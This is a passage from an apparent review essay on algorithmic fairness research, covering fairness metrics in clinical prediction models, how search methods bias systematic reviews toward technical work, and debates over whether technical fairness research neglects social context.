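The complaint that medicine is thinly covered is out of date for the number of papers on medicine as a whole, but it still holds for many specialties, for tests on new patients and for the involvement of clinicians. General reviewers such as Xivuri and Twinomurinzi rank health among the most studied sectors, and Liu and colleagues' collection contains more papers than the one Hort and colleagues gathered on bias mitigation across all sectors. The small early reviews made the field look emptier than it was.

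The uneven coverage matters more because results from one specialty may not carry over to another. Xu and colleagues describe two studies of whether the balance of men and women in the training data affects how well a model performs for each sex. Accuracy differed significantly between the sexes in the study of chest X-rays, but in the study of brain scans the model performed about as well on the under-represented group as on the other. A rheumatologist deciding whether to collect more data on men could not rely on either result.

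### Whether the makers of risk models check them

The 467 papers come from researchers who set out to study fairness. Most people who build clinical models have other aims, and theirs are the models doctors are likely to use. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined papers on predicting cardiovascular disease and severe COVID-19. They searched Google Scholar in November 2023 and, from the first 1,000 results for each disease, kept highly cited papers from high-impact journals. None of the resulting 23 papers on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19 reported a fairness metric.

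Rountree and colleagues had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better, because fairness metrics were already well known when the pandemic began. Their result depends on what counts as a fairness metric. They say it was fairly common for researchers to compare a model's performance between men and women or between racial groups, which Liu and colleagues would have counted as a performance-based fairness metric. The researchers who developed these risk models had therefore often measured differences between groups, but had seldom discussed what those differences meant for patients.

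Rountree and colleagues suggest that the reasons are a lack of diverse data and of clear advice on how to use the metrics. Their evidence for the first is mixed. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, more than half of the patients belonged to one group. That alone shows little, because a representative sample of British or American adults would also be mostly white. They also cite a study by Hippisley-Cox and colleagues with over nine million patients, more than 85% of whom were white or had no recorded ethnicity. But even 1% of nine million is 90,000 people, which is plenty for comparing error rates, so a shortage of data can't be the main obstacle in a study of that size.

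The lack of clear advice is a better explanation. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, searched five databases for work from 2014 to October 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Researchers had designed only 19 of the 63 for health care, and only one measured whether using a model does patients more good than harm. Twenty of the 42 publications came from AI research and 14 from biomedical research. There are probably more metrics, because the database search found only 19 of the publications and the rest came from reference lists.

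In an earlier version of this review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) advise against equalized odds, despite its popularity, because it merges two kinds of error that a doctor needs to see separately. They prefer to compare how well a model ranks patients in each group and how well it is calibrated. They also point out that most metrics come without an estimate of uncertainty, so a doctor can't tell whether a gap in a small group of patients is due to chance.

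### When equal rates are the wrong aim

Making a rate equal across groups can be a mistake when one group has more disease than another. Urinary infections in small children are an example. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of such an infection in feverish children under two. Children this young can't provide a urine sample on demand, so getting one quickly means passing a catheter into the bladder, which is uncomfortable. The calculator recommends a catheter if the estimated risk is at least 2%.

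Girls get these infections more often than circumcised boys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calculator estimates every child's risk correctly:

| | Girls | Circumcised boys |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a fever | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk half | 500 at 12% | 500 at 3% |
| Lower-risk half | 500 at 4% | 500 at 1% |
| Infections | 80 | 20 |
| Children at or above the 2% cutoff | 1,000 | 500 |
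| Infections among them | 80 | 15 |
| True positive rate | 80/80 = 1.0 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

The calculator fails demographic parity because it recommends a catheter for all the girls and half of the boys. It also fails equal opportunity because it catches every infection in girls but only three quarters of those in boys. Yet its estimates are correct, and it applies the same cutoff to everyone.

Doctors could equalise the true positive rates in two simple ways. They could use a catheter on the other 500 boys, which would find five more infections but put 495 healthy boys through the procedure. That is 100 catheters for each infection found, whereas a cutoff of 2% implies that doctors think 50 is the most they can justify. Or they could stop testing the 500 girls at lower risk, which would lower the true positive rate for girls to 0.75, the same as for boys, and leave 20 infected girls without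 a diagnosis.

Matos and colleagues favour a measure called net benefit, which makes this trade-off explicit. If p is again the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

net benefit = pT − (1 − p)Fw,

where w is the odds at the cutoff, here 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. In other words, finding one infection is worth 49 unnecessary catheters. For the boys, net benefit is 0.015 − 0.485/49, or about 0.005. If doctors tested all of the boys, it would be 0.02 − 0.98/49, which is zero, so they would do no better than by testing none. For the girls, it would fall from about 0.061 to 0.051 if doctors tested only the higher-risk half. Both ways of making the rates equal therefore leave one group worse off and the other no better.

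Equal net benefit would also be a poor aim. Girls gain far more from the calculator than boys do, mainly because infections are more common in girls. In their 2025 version, Matos and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of equality between groups. This avoids making a model worse for some patients to close a gap. But somebody has to set the minimum, and Matos and colleagues acknowledge that a group that benefits less may still have a legitimate complaint. If a model deteriorates as patients and treatments change, that group may be harmed first.

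All of this assumes that the difference in disease is real, which is often in doubt with race. The first version of UTICalc, from 2018, used race as a predictor and recommended fewer catheters for black children. A lower recorded rate of infection could have a medical cause, but it could also mean that doctors had tested black children less often. When race stands in for another factor, Liu and colleagues advise researchers to find that factor and use it instead. For example, a US calculator for donated kidneys predicted that kidneys from black donors were more likely to fail. Later research suggested that certain genetic variants may explain the difference, and testing for them would avoid penalising every black donor.

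In 2022, the developers of UTICalc replaced race with two other predictors, how long the fever had lasted and whether the child had had a urinary tract infection before. Anderson and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the gap in true positive rates between black children and others was significantly narrower in the new one. They then used a decision tree to work out what would happen to each child, covering the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and the chance that an infection would resist them. They gave each possible outcome a value and calculated the average, called expected utility, which was almost the same for both versions (0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without).

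The new version changed the recommendation for 77 of the 292 children in the comparison. Among black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and seven lost one. Among the other children, eight gained a recommendation and 35 lost one. The racial gap in expected utility did not change significantly, so Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions do not necessarily lead to fairer outcomes.

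The general point is sound, as the example of girls and boys shows, but the evidence from UTICalc is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The gap in expected utility fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but Anderson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.44 for this change, which is hard to reconcile with the small standard deviation they give. They also based the value of each outcome on what an insurer or patient might pay, so a child's pain counts only as far as it costs money. Valuing outcomes differently could make the change look larger or smaller, and choosing a method requires the judgement of doctors and parents as well as statisticians.

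## Whether technical work predominates in the field or only in the searches

Reviewers tend to find that most fairness research is technical, even when they agree on little else. Hall and Ellis found this for work on gender bias, and Hashky and Ragan found it for proposed remedies. But the finding would reveal little about the field if it resulted from where the reviewers searched. Searches of machine learning conference proceedings will find work by engineers, and searches of law journals will find work by lawyers. Valença and de Souza Santos built a similar contrast into their two searches, so their figures can't establish whether technical work predominates in the field. Three other reviews, from 2021 to 2023, also report a technical emphasis, and their search methods differ enough to show how much the choice of search matters.

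### Two samples with different answers

Dolata and colleagues provide the most useful figures because they searched in two ways and reported the results separately. Their abstract gives 310 articles, but their appendix lists 280, all from 2017 to 2020. The figures here come from the appendix.

Their conference sample came from FAccT and three much larger computing conferences, KDD, ICML and NeurIPS. Together, these had published 9,392 items. The team searched the titles for words such as "fair", "justice", "bias" and "discriminate", which left 187 papers, and kept 166 of them after reading the abstracts.

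The search for the multidisciplinary sample used Scopus, a database that covers most academic fields. An article qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a phrase such as "algorithmic fairness", "fair AI" or "AI bias", and if its outlet was in the top quarter for its discipline. The search returned 149 articles, of which 69 were kept. Following citations added another 45.

One senior researcher did most of the coding, and two colleagues helped design the scheme and decide difficult cases. They coded a paper as technical if it treated unfairness as something that originates in data or that mathematics can express, and as social if it treated fairness as a human phenomenon. They kept a third label, sociotechnical, for papers that give the technical and social parts of a system equal weight and try to improve them together. No paper met that standard, so the team counted the several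 papers that called themselves sociotechnical as social.

| Where the papers came from | Papers | Technical | Social | Share technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD, ICML and NeurIPS | 119 | 114 | 5 | 96% |
| FAccT | 47 | 34 | 13 | 72% |
| All four conferences | 166 | 148 | 18 | 89% |
| Multidisciplinary search | 114 | 62 | 52 | 54% |
| Both samples | 280 | 210 | 70 | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% is an average of two very different rates, and it depends on how many papers each search happened to produce. Let w be the share of all fairness research that appears at conferences like these four. If the two samples are typical of the work inside and outside such conferences, then

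technical share = 0.892w + 0.544(1 − w).

In the collected papers, w is 166/280, or 0.59. Other values give other answers:

| Share of research from such conferences (w) | Technical share of the whole |
|---|---|
| 0.59 (as collected) | 75% |
| 0.50 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 63% |
| 0.10 | 58% |
| 0 | 54% |

Technical papers are in the majority whatever w is, but this is weaker evidence that they predominate than it seems, because their majority outside the conferences is small. If the team had coded six of those 62 technical papers as social, social papers would have outnumbered technical ones there. And if the true technical share outside the conferences were 40%, technical work would be a minority of the field whenever the conferences supplied less than about a fifth of all papers.

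### Papers near the line

Another team might have coded several of the 62 papers differently. They include a study of how AI practitioners assign ethical responsibility, a test of public attitudes to three definitions of fairness, and a critique of the limits of data protection law. They also include a satire by Keyes, Durbin and Hutson, which describes an algorithm for turning elderly people into nutritious slurry in order to mock the idea that a fair, accountable and transparent system must be an ethical one. Dolata and colleagues list this paper as technical engineering.

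In the conference sample, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's paper on sex and machine learning is also listed as technical engineering. Yet Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, cite it for its social argument that an algorithm's designers should not treat gender as an isolated physical feature, because gender affects which courses people apply for and what opportunities they have had.

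Conversely, some technical papers were probably misclassified as social. Veale and Binns's paper on reducing discrimination without collecting sensitive data counts as social, though its method is engineering. The safest conclusion is that the papers from the multidisciplinary search divide about evenly between technical and social work.

Dolata and colleagues also recorded each paper's method, which takes less judgement than deciding how its authors think about fairness.

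| Method | Conference sample (166) | Multidisciplinary sample (114) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering a new metric or technique | 121 | 30 |
| Mathematical proof | 14 | 1 |
| Exploring bias in a dataset, case or field | 16 | 21 |
| Reviewing literature | 8 | 22 |
| Argument or critique | 2 | 23 |
| Surveys, interviews or user experiments | 5 | 17 |

Engineering and proofs together make up 81% of the conference papers but only 27% of the others. On this measure, most research in the field is technical only if more than about 42% of it comes from conferences like these four.

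The two measures differ because someone can take a technical view of fairness without building anything. Hellman's article on measuring algorithmic fairness is an argument published in a law review, yet it falls under the technical perspective. The claim that technical thinking dominates the field is therefore better supported than the claim that most researchers are engineers.

### What each side takes for granted

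Dolata and colleagues used these codes to sort the papers into groups, then read each group for the assumptions behind it.

| Side | Assumption | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Engineering | Every problem of unfairness has a technical solution |
| Technical | Equivalence | Definitions of fairness are interchangeable, so a researcher can choose whichever performs best |
| Technical | Translation | A formula can express a legal or moral idea without losing anything |
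| Technical | Distributiveness | Every unfairness is an uneven distribution of something |
| Technical | Explicitness | People can list the relevant prejudices and protected groups in advance |
| Technical | Independence | A method that works on one dataset, on old data or by itself will also work elsewhere, later and inside a larger system |
| Social | Black box | Technical methods are all much the same |
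| Social | Bad actor | The blame lies either with the technology or with people |
| Social | Purity | Either the courts or the algorithms can decide without bias |

Their best example of what the technical side can miss concerns distributiveness. If face recognition fails for some people of colour, it is an affront to their dignity. Many engineers would restate the problem as unequal recognition rates across groups, which is easier to work on but omits the affront to dignity. Another example is a person who behaves in exactly the same way in two successive years but may get different decisions, because other people changed their behaviour and the model adapted to them. Comparing groups would not reveal this.

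On the social side, the purity assumption appears in a dispute among legal writers. Some idealise the courts and reject help from algorithms, while others want code to replace the current sentencing system. Plenty of evidence shows that both judges and software make unfair decisions, so neither is a good standard for judging the other.

The team considered these assumptions typical, but not every paper makes all of them. The team illustrated them with quotations and didn't count how often they occur. The charge of independence is easy to believe, given how many researchers test their methods on the same few old datasets. The charge of equivalence is more doubtful. One of the team's examples is a paper by Quadrianto and Sharmanska, who wanted a single framework that could handle any definition of fairness. But a researcher might want such a framework precisely because the definitions differ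 and somebody else has to choose between them. The proofs that the popular definitions conflict also came from mathematicians and computer scientists.

### Social research that the searches missed

Both searches probably missed social research. The Scopus search required a word such as "fair", "justice" or "bias" next to "algorithmic", "AI", "machine learning" or a similar term. Computer scientists use such phrases, but a lawyer is more likely to write about discrimination by lenders, and a sociologist about inequality in welfare offices.

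The search seems to have missed a 2018 law review article by Hertza on credit reporting in the United States. A federal law from the 1970s lets consumers see the loan history in their credit reports. Banks now also use information that the law does not cover, such as social media profiles and browsing history, so a rejected applicant may be unable to challenge the decision. The article is plainly research on whether automated decisions are fair, and it falls within the right years, but it is missing from the 280 papers. Lenders and Oloo found it, probably because they searched HeinOnline, a database of legal publications.

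The title search had a similar weakness. A study by Marda and Narayan of predictive policing in New Delhi appeared at FAccT in 2020, but its title contains none of the usual words for fairness, and it isn't in the conference sample. Dolata and colleagues kept only 47 of the 127 FAccT items, or 37%, whereas Laufer and colleagues judged that 69% of that conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 dealt with fairness. Laufer and colleagues labelled 61% of FAccT papers as science or engineering, compared with the 72% that count as technical in the smaller sample. The two teams used different labels and slightly different years, but the gap is consistent with social papers having less predictable titles.

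The searches also missed technical work. For example, the conference sample leaves out the main language technology conferences, where Blodgett and colleagues found most of their 146 papers on bias. The 280 papers don't show whether the searches missed more technical or non-technical work.

### A search that asked for engineering

Pagano, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) got even more technical results in their systematic review, *Bias and Unfairness in Machine Learning Models*. They searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 2017 to early 2022, found 128 articles and kept 45. Most of the articles were about ways of detecting or reducing bias. The gaps they report are also technical: few studies deal with more than two possible outcomes or use several metrics, and researchers have yet to establish which metrics suit which situations.

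An earlier version of the review, *Bias and unfairness in machine learning models* (2022), gives the exact search terms. An article matched the first search if it contained "deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers) together with "bias" or "sensitive attribute" and with "fair" or "mitigation strategies". It also matched if it contained "machine learning" together with the name of a fairness toolkit (AIF360, Aequitas or FairLearn). A researcher who interviewed rejected loan applicants would have little reason to use any of these combinations. Much technical work would also fail to match, because many researchers test their methods on small tables of data that don't need deep learning.

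Pagano and colleagues then ran the 99 articles from this search through software that suggests search terms by finding words that often occur together. The resulting search required, among other things, either "mitigation strategies" or "rights reserved". The second phrase almost certainly came from the copyright notices that publishers attach to abstracts, so whether an article qualified could depend on who had published it. This search supplied 16 articles. The other 29 came from Google Scholar, where the team again required the exact phrase "deep learning". To keep out preprints, they also excluded results that contained the word "preprint" or the name of either of two paper-sharing websites. Google Scholar normally searches the full text, so this may have removed published articles that only cited a preprint.

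The 45 articles include a little social research, such as one article on the politics of algorithms in criminal justice and another that argues for a new "technology diplomacy". The copyright phrase may have helped the search find this work, since it had nothing to do with engineering. But a search for mitigation strategies and software toolkits will find mostly engineering, so this review provides almost no evidence about the balance of the field.

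In the published peer reviews of *Bias and Unfairness in Machine Learning Models*, one anonymous reviewer recommends that the article be "not accepted due to limitations of the search question" and says these limitations make the conclusions less valuable. The reviewer does not specify the limitations. Another reviewer was satisfied, and the journal published the article.

The objection does less to weaken what Pagano and colleagues say about technical research itself. They criticize studies with only two outcomes, a problem that Chouldechova and Roth, and Caton and Haas, had already noticed without using these search terms. Readers can also see what went wrong with the search only because the team reported it in such detail.

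### A technical emphasis of another kind

Xivuri and Twinomurinzi (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, examined 47 articles and recorded each one's focus, research method, sector, practices and location. They say most of the research is conceptual and concentrates on technical aspects of narrow AI. Citing this as further proof that researchers neglect society would be a mistake.

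"Narrow AI" means systems that perform particular tasks, as opposed to a general AI that could do most of what people can, or a "super AI" that could do more, so that finding compares kinds of AI. When Xivuri and Twinomurinzi compare aspects of fairness, they find that researchers pay more attention to the technical and the social or human aspects than to the economic ones. Because they count social research among the better-covered aspects, they disagree on this point with most of the reviewers who complain that technical work dominates.

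Xivuri and Twinomurinzi's use of the word "conceptual" is also hard to reconcile with the other 2021 review, in which 151 of 280 papers (54%) engineered and tested a new method. The two teams may have found different kinds of papers. Xivuri and Twinomurinzi presented their review at a conference on electronic business, services and society, and may have had a different literature in mind. They may also have used "conceptual" for papers that other reviewers would call engineering, such as those that propose a new definition of fairness, and they complain that the field lacks agreed terms.

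On sectors, they found that most research dealt with public services, especially criminal justice and immigration, with health in second place.

### A wider search

Lenders and Oloo searched much more widely. They screened 6,027 results from Web of Science, HeinOnline and the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, and kept 1,570 papers in computer science and law from about 15 years. They didn't sort the papers into technical and social, so their results can't be used to check the figure of 75% directly. However, they did record whether each paper concentrated on a particular field of use, group of people or technology.

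They counted a paper that tested a new method on the COMPAS data as research on criminal justice only if it went further, for instance by consulting experts or considering the relevant law. By this strict standard, 12% of papers dealt with a specific field in 2016 and 28% in 2023, so 72% were generic in 2023. Dolata and colleagues had classed 203 of their 280 papers, or 73%, as generic. The close match is partly luck, because the years and rules differ, but both searches show that most fairness research isn't about any particular setting.

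Few papers focused on a particular group of people. Their share was between 2% and 6% from 2017 to 2019 and about 10% in 2023. Only eight papers over the whole period were about people with disabilities. The share of papers about classification fell from 64% in 2018 to 46% in 2023, so the range of technologies was widening.

Lawyers were much more likely than computer scientists to write about a specific field or group. They were less specific about technology, and nearly all of them discussed either classification or AI in general. These figures give some support to the complaint that social writers treat technical methods as a black box.

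The wider search also had limits. Lenders and Oloo left out the term "bias" because statisticians also use it in a neutral sense and it returned too many results. They must have missed many papers as a result, since "bias" is the usual term in research on language technology. They covered only computer science and law, and coded the papers from titles and abstracts alone.

### Eight reviews compared

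| Review | Where and when the reviewers looked | Papers kept | Main gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolata and colleagues | Four computing conferences and Scopus, 2017–2020 | 280 | No approach that joins the technical and the social |
| Pagano and colleagues | Three databases and Google Scholar, 2017–2022 | 45 | Few studies with several outcomes or metrics |
| Xivuri and Twinomurinzi | A systematic search, up to 2021 | 47 | No agreed terms, little on economic aspects |
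| Lenders and Oloo | Web of Science, HeinOnline, FAccT and AIES, about 15 years | 1,570 | Too little on specific fields, groups and regions |
| Hort and colleagues | Six repositories, earlier surveys and citations, up to 2022 | 341 | Weak testing of mitigation methods |
| Birhane and colleagues | FAccT and AIES, 2018–2021 | 526, or 535 according to Lenders and Oloo | Little attention to the people harmed |
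| Hashky and Ragan | Seven computing conferences, 2018–2024 | 100 | Few roles for anyone except engineers |
| Liu and colleagues | Five databases, up to September 2024 | 467 | Many medical specialties hardly studied, few clinicians involved |

The gaps that reviews report correspond fairly closely to the papers they searched for. Reviewers who collected mitigation methods criticized how researchers test them, and reviewers who collected medical papers noted the absence of doctors. The gaps can still be real, but the eight reviews don't necessarily disagree when they report different ones, because most of them described different sets of papers.

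A few findings hold in both the narrower and wider searches. Most papers are generic, and most come from or concern rich Western countries. In the wider search, 82 papers named the United States in the title or abstract and 60 named Europe, but only seven named India and three named Africa. This search and its databases may both have missed work from poorer countries, especially work in other languages. Health is among the most studied fields in both reviews that ranked them.

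Technical work clearly predominates at the big machine learning conferences, where 96% of the sampled fairness papers were technical. At FAccT the figure is between 61% and 72%, depending on who coded the papers. In Hall and Ellis's search on gender bias, it is about two thirds. Outside computing, technical and non-technical work are roughly balanced, and the search that found this favoured computer scientists' vocabulary. Technical work therefore predominates in computing and probably in the literature as a whole, though no one has shown the latter.

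The size of the computing conferences explains much of this. KDD, ICML and NeurIPS published 9,265 items in the period that Dolata and colleagues studied. Their sample included only 1.3% of these, but that was still 119 papers, two and a half times as many as came from FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness. Technical work could therefore predominate even if no one decided that social questions were unimportant.

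### A sample that would settle the question

The reweighting calculation shows that data are missing on how much fairness research each discipline produces and how technical that research is. A team could estimate both by sampling each discipline separately.

To test whether technical work predominates in the field, reviewers would first divide publications into perhaps five groups, such as machine learning, human-computer interaction, law, medicine, and the social sciences with philosophy. They would search each group using its own vocabulary, so that lawyers' articles on "disparate impact" and sociologists' articles on "inequality" had a fair chance of appearing. They should also count books, since scholars in some of these disciplines publish much of their best work in books.

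Next, the team would estimate how many of the results were relevant. Suppose the search in law returned 10,000 records and the team read a random 500 of them. If 100 of those were about the fairness of automated decisions, about 2,000 of the 10,000 would be relevant. To estimate how many relevant works the search had missed, the team could compare its results with university reading lists compiled by teachers of the subject. If the search had found only 60 of 100 relevant works on those lists, a better estimate of the total would be 2,000/0.6, or about 3,300.

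The team would then code a random sample of relevant works from each group. If group i contains Nᵢ relevant works and a share Tᵢ of its sample is technical,

technical share of the field = (N₁T₁ + N₂T₂ + … + N₅T₅) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N₅).

With 200 works from each group, each Tᵢ would be within about seven percentage points of its true value in 19 samples out of 20. The 1,000 works are fewer than Lenders and Oloo annotated, but the coders would have to read whole papers. Two people should code every work without seeing its authors or where it appeared, and record its view of fairness separately from its method. They would also need a code for works that are both technical and social. Sorting works by their authors' disciplines would be quicker but unreliable. Lenders and Oloo found that many computer scientists listed law as a field of expertise merely because they worked on fairness.

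Someone would still have to decide what counts as fairness research. An ethnography of a welfare office may examine unfair automated decisions at length without using the word "fairness". Including such work would raise the share of social research, perhaps considerably, so the team should publish one figure that includes it and one that doesn't.

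## Whether the shortage of social research is a fault

Even if 70% of fairness research were technical, that would not show that the balance was wrong, because nobody has established what the right share would be. Critics have to show that when technical researchers ignore society, their results mislead people or fail in a real court or company, while defenders have to show that specialists can work separately and leave others to combine the results.

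### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, blame abstraction, the practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Computer science depends on abstraction, but they think it misleads researchers about fairness, which is a property of courts and employers and not of the software inside them. They describe five errors, or traps:

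- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that is supposed to be fair, such as the judge who reads a risk score.
- The portability trap is moving a tool from one setting to another, such as from hiring to the courts, where its assumptions may not hold.
- The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and is open to political dispute.
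- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology.

Risk scores show how the framing trap works. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, A and B, and a score recommends jail before trial for 300 in each. These recommendations meet demographic parity, but judges usually treat a score as advice. If they release 40% of the group A defendants recommended for jail and 10% of those in group B, and otherwise follow the score, the court jails 180 people from group A and 270 from group B.

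Judges can undo the guarantee even if they ignore group membership. Suppose they jail only the defendants with the highest scores, of whom 100 are in group A and 200 in group B. Twice as many people from group B as from group A go to jail, because the judges used a different cutoff from the one at which the designers equalised the groups.

The other traps also apply to the same score. Judges may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's interference. Defendants may lie on the COMPAS questionnaire, which asked how many of their friends had been arrested. A metric that suits hiring may not suit a court, because a false positive means an extra interview for an employer but can put a defendant in jail. A city that wants fewer people in jail might do better to release everyone charged with a non-violent crime, which requires no score.

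The 80% rule in US discrimination law illustrates the formalism trap. A selection rate below 80% of another group's is only the start of a legal argument. The employer can reply that the requirement is necessary for the job, and the complainant can answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the diploma had little to do with the work. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the same requirement, with the same effect on black employees, would have been legal if the job had needed it. A formula that compares only selection rates can't distinguish the two cases.

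Two of the five authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the paper that turned this rule into a formula, so they were partly criticising their own work. The five argue from examples and don't count how many papers fall into each trap. They call most individual papers in the field "excellent on their own terms". They object to how engineers work, so more papers by sociologists would not resolve the objection unless engineers used them. They ask engineers to include at least one human or institutional element when they model a system or, failing that, to state clearly where their results stop applying.

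*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) makes the same criticism of research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Researchers who treat this trade-off as a mathematical problem can fall into the framing trap before they run any experiments.

### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a flawless score could be unjust. Under what Green calls formal fairness, a decision is fair if it treats people the same when they are alike at the time it is made. Judging substantive fairness also requires looking at the conditions that made the groups differ and at how the decision affects people afterwards.

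Green imagines a risk score that never makes a mistake, which would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. At the reoffending rates implied by ProPublica's figures, it would flag just over half of black defendants and about 39% of white defendants. Green thinks much of this difference in risk is real and not just a product of biased arrests, but blames it on past and present discrimination. A court that followed the score would in effect punish black communities for conditions others had imposed on them. Demographic parity would reveal the gap, but a court could satisfy that metric by jailing more white defendants, which would help nobody.

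Green therefore recommends changing the conditions around the decision. Governments could reduce the difference in risk, for example by widening access to education, welfare and housing, all of which research has linked to less crime. They could also reduce the harm a high score does to a defendant. Several US jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. If defendants with high scores were given transport to court instead of being detained, unequal false positive rates would matter much less, although the proof that the metrics conflict would still hold. Green keeps the ordinary metrics for cases in which neither the group differences nor the decision reflects a social hierarchy.

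This plan suits a legislature better than a judge, who has to decide today and can't reduce poverty first. Green also claims that risk scores hinder reform by making it seem legitimate to jail people for crimes they might commit. If that is true, courts have a reason to avoid the scores even in the meantime, but this political claim needs evidence from places that have adopted the scores.

Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, report a "critical lack" of literature connecting fair machine learning with philosophy, sociology and law. Without it, they say, the choice of a metric stays purely technical. They try to make this connection by explaining the legal and philosophical ideas behind popular metrics. Their table of terms shows why it is needed, since "bias" usually means an unfair preference to a philosopher but can mean a systematic error or an extra set of weights in a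 neural network to a computer scientist. Because the shortage is of work that links the disciplines, it could persist even if philosophers and lawyers wrote a great deal about fairness.

### The case for specialising

If specialists are good at different things, a literature made up of narrow papers may be more useful than one in which every researcher attempts everything. For example, a court can use both a statistician's proof that a score can't meet two requirements at once and a sociologist's interviews with defendants, and neither researcher needs to do the other's work.

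In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) defend technical work while accepting much of the criticism. They reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, but say that computing can help people measure a problem, state exactly what they want, recognise what technology can't do, and notice an older problem, such as poverty, behind a new tool. The group includes Kleinberg and Raghavan, who helped prove that fairness metrics conflict, and Barocas also worked with Blodgett on the review of language technology.

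Having to state a goal exactly can expose a conflict that ordinary words conceal. A city might promise to protect families from financial ruin. It could try to minimise the number of families who are ruined, or to minimise the risk for the worst-off family. Abebe and colleagues report that these goals can put households in exactly opposite orders of priority. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the city can afford one subsidy:

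| | Family X | Family Y |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of ruin without the subsidy | 90% | 50% |
| Risk of ruin with the subsidy | 80% | 10% |
| Expected number of families ruined if this one gets it | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Highest remaining risk if this one gets it | 80% | 90% |

The first goal favours family Y and the second favours family X. A councillor could support "protecting families from ruin" for years without noticing the choice between them, but a programmer has to make that choice before the software will run. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that the programmer may make it badly or in private.

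Technical findings have sometimes helped people outside computing stop a project. US immigration officials planned to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would contribute to society. A group of computing experts wrote that no computational method could assess this reliably, and the officials later dropped the plan. Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face analysis software worked worse for women and for people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict face recognition. The case also shows the risk that a company will respond to a finding of bias by making its surveillance more accurate.

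Green replies that formal work clarifies only the options that researchers put into the model. If a model allows a court only to jail or release people, it can show the trade-off between the two precisely while hiding the option of helping defendants get to their hearings. The objection is sound, but it is a reason to add options to the model as well as to distrust it.

Formal methods can also show that popular metrics are poor guides. In a much expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) considered a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They proved that several common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than another available policy. Under one prominent definition of fairness, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

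The hiring example shows how a metric can cause such waste. To achieve equalized odds, the employer held a lottery among the rejected members of group B and ended up with 32 people from the group, 16 of them qualified. An employer who had scores for everyone could keep the 20 people already selected and add the 12 most promising of the rest. Group B would get the same number of places, and more of them would probably go to qualified people.

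Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that designers should weigh the consequences of each policy directly. They agree with the social critics that satisfying a metric is not enough, although they reached that view through proofs. Their approach increases the need for social research, because a court weighing the consequences of jailing someone has to know how detention affects that person's job and family.

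### Whether others can use the results

The main disagreement is over whether technical results remain usable when researchers leave the social questions to others. The answer probably depends on the kind of result. A proof about risk scores holds in every court, and an audit of a company's software is useful to campaigners whether or not the auditor understands campaigning. A mitigation method is less dependable, because the equal rates it is meant to produce depend on what people do with the outputs. Since more than half of the papers in Dolata and colleagues' sample developed a metric or technique, the critics' argument applies to much, but not all, of the literature.

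Sometimes a researcher needs social knowledge to choose the right test. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse reliable minority applicants in poorer areas. An analyst who tested only calibration would approve the scores, but one familiar with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood, would know to check for this.

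Research findings can also lose their caveats before they reach the people who use them. De Troya and colleagues (2025) argue that passing information between separate disciplines requires abstraction, which can remove details that matter for social problems. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite it to show that people outside research rely on these metrics, often without appreciating their faults.

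Technical researchers can broaden the scope of their work themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, studies networks and rankings in which one person's result depends on other people's. For example, a route planner can improve traffic overall while diverting customers away from one neighbourhood's shops. This approach improves on treating people as isolated records. But "structural" here means relations among the people or places in a model, so the analysis could still leave out a judge's habits or a city's housing policy.

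### Evidence on use

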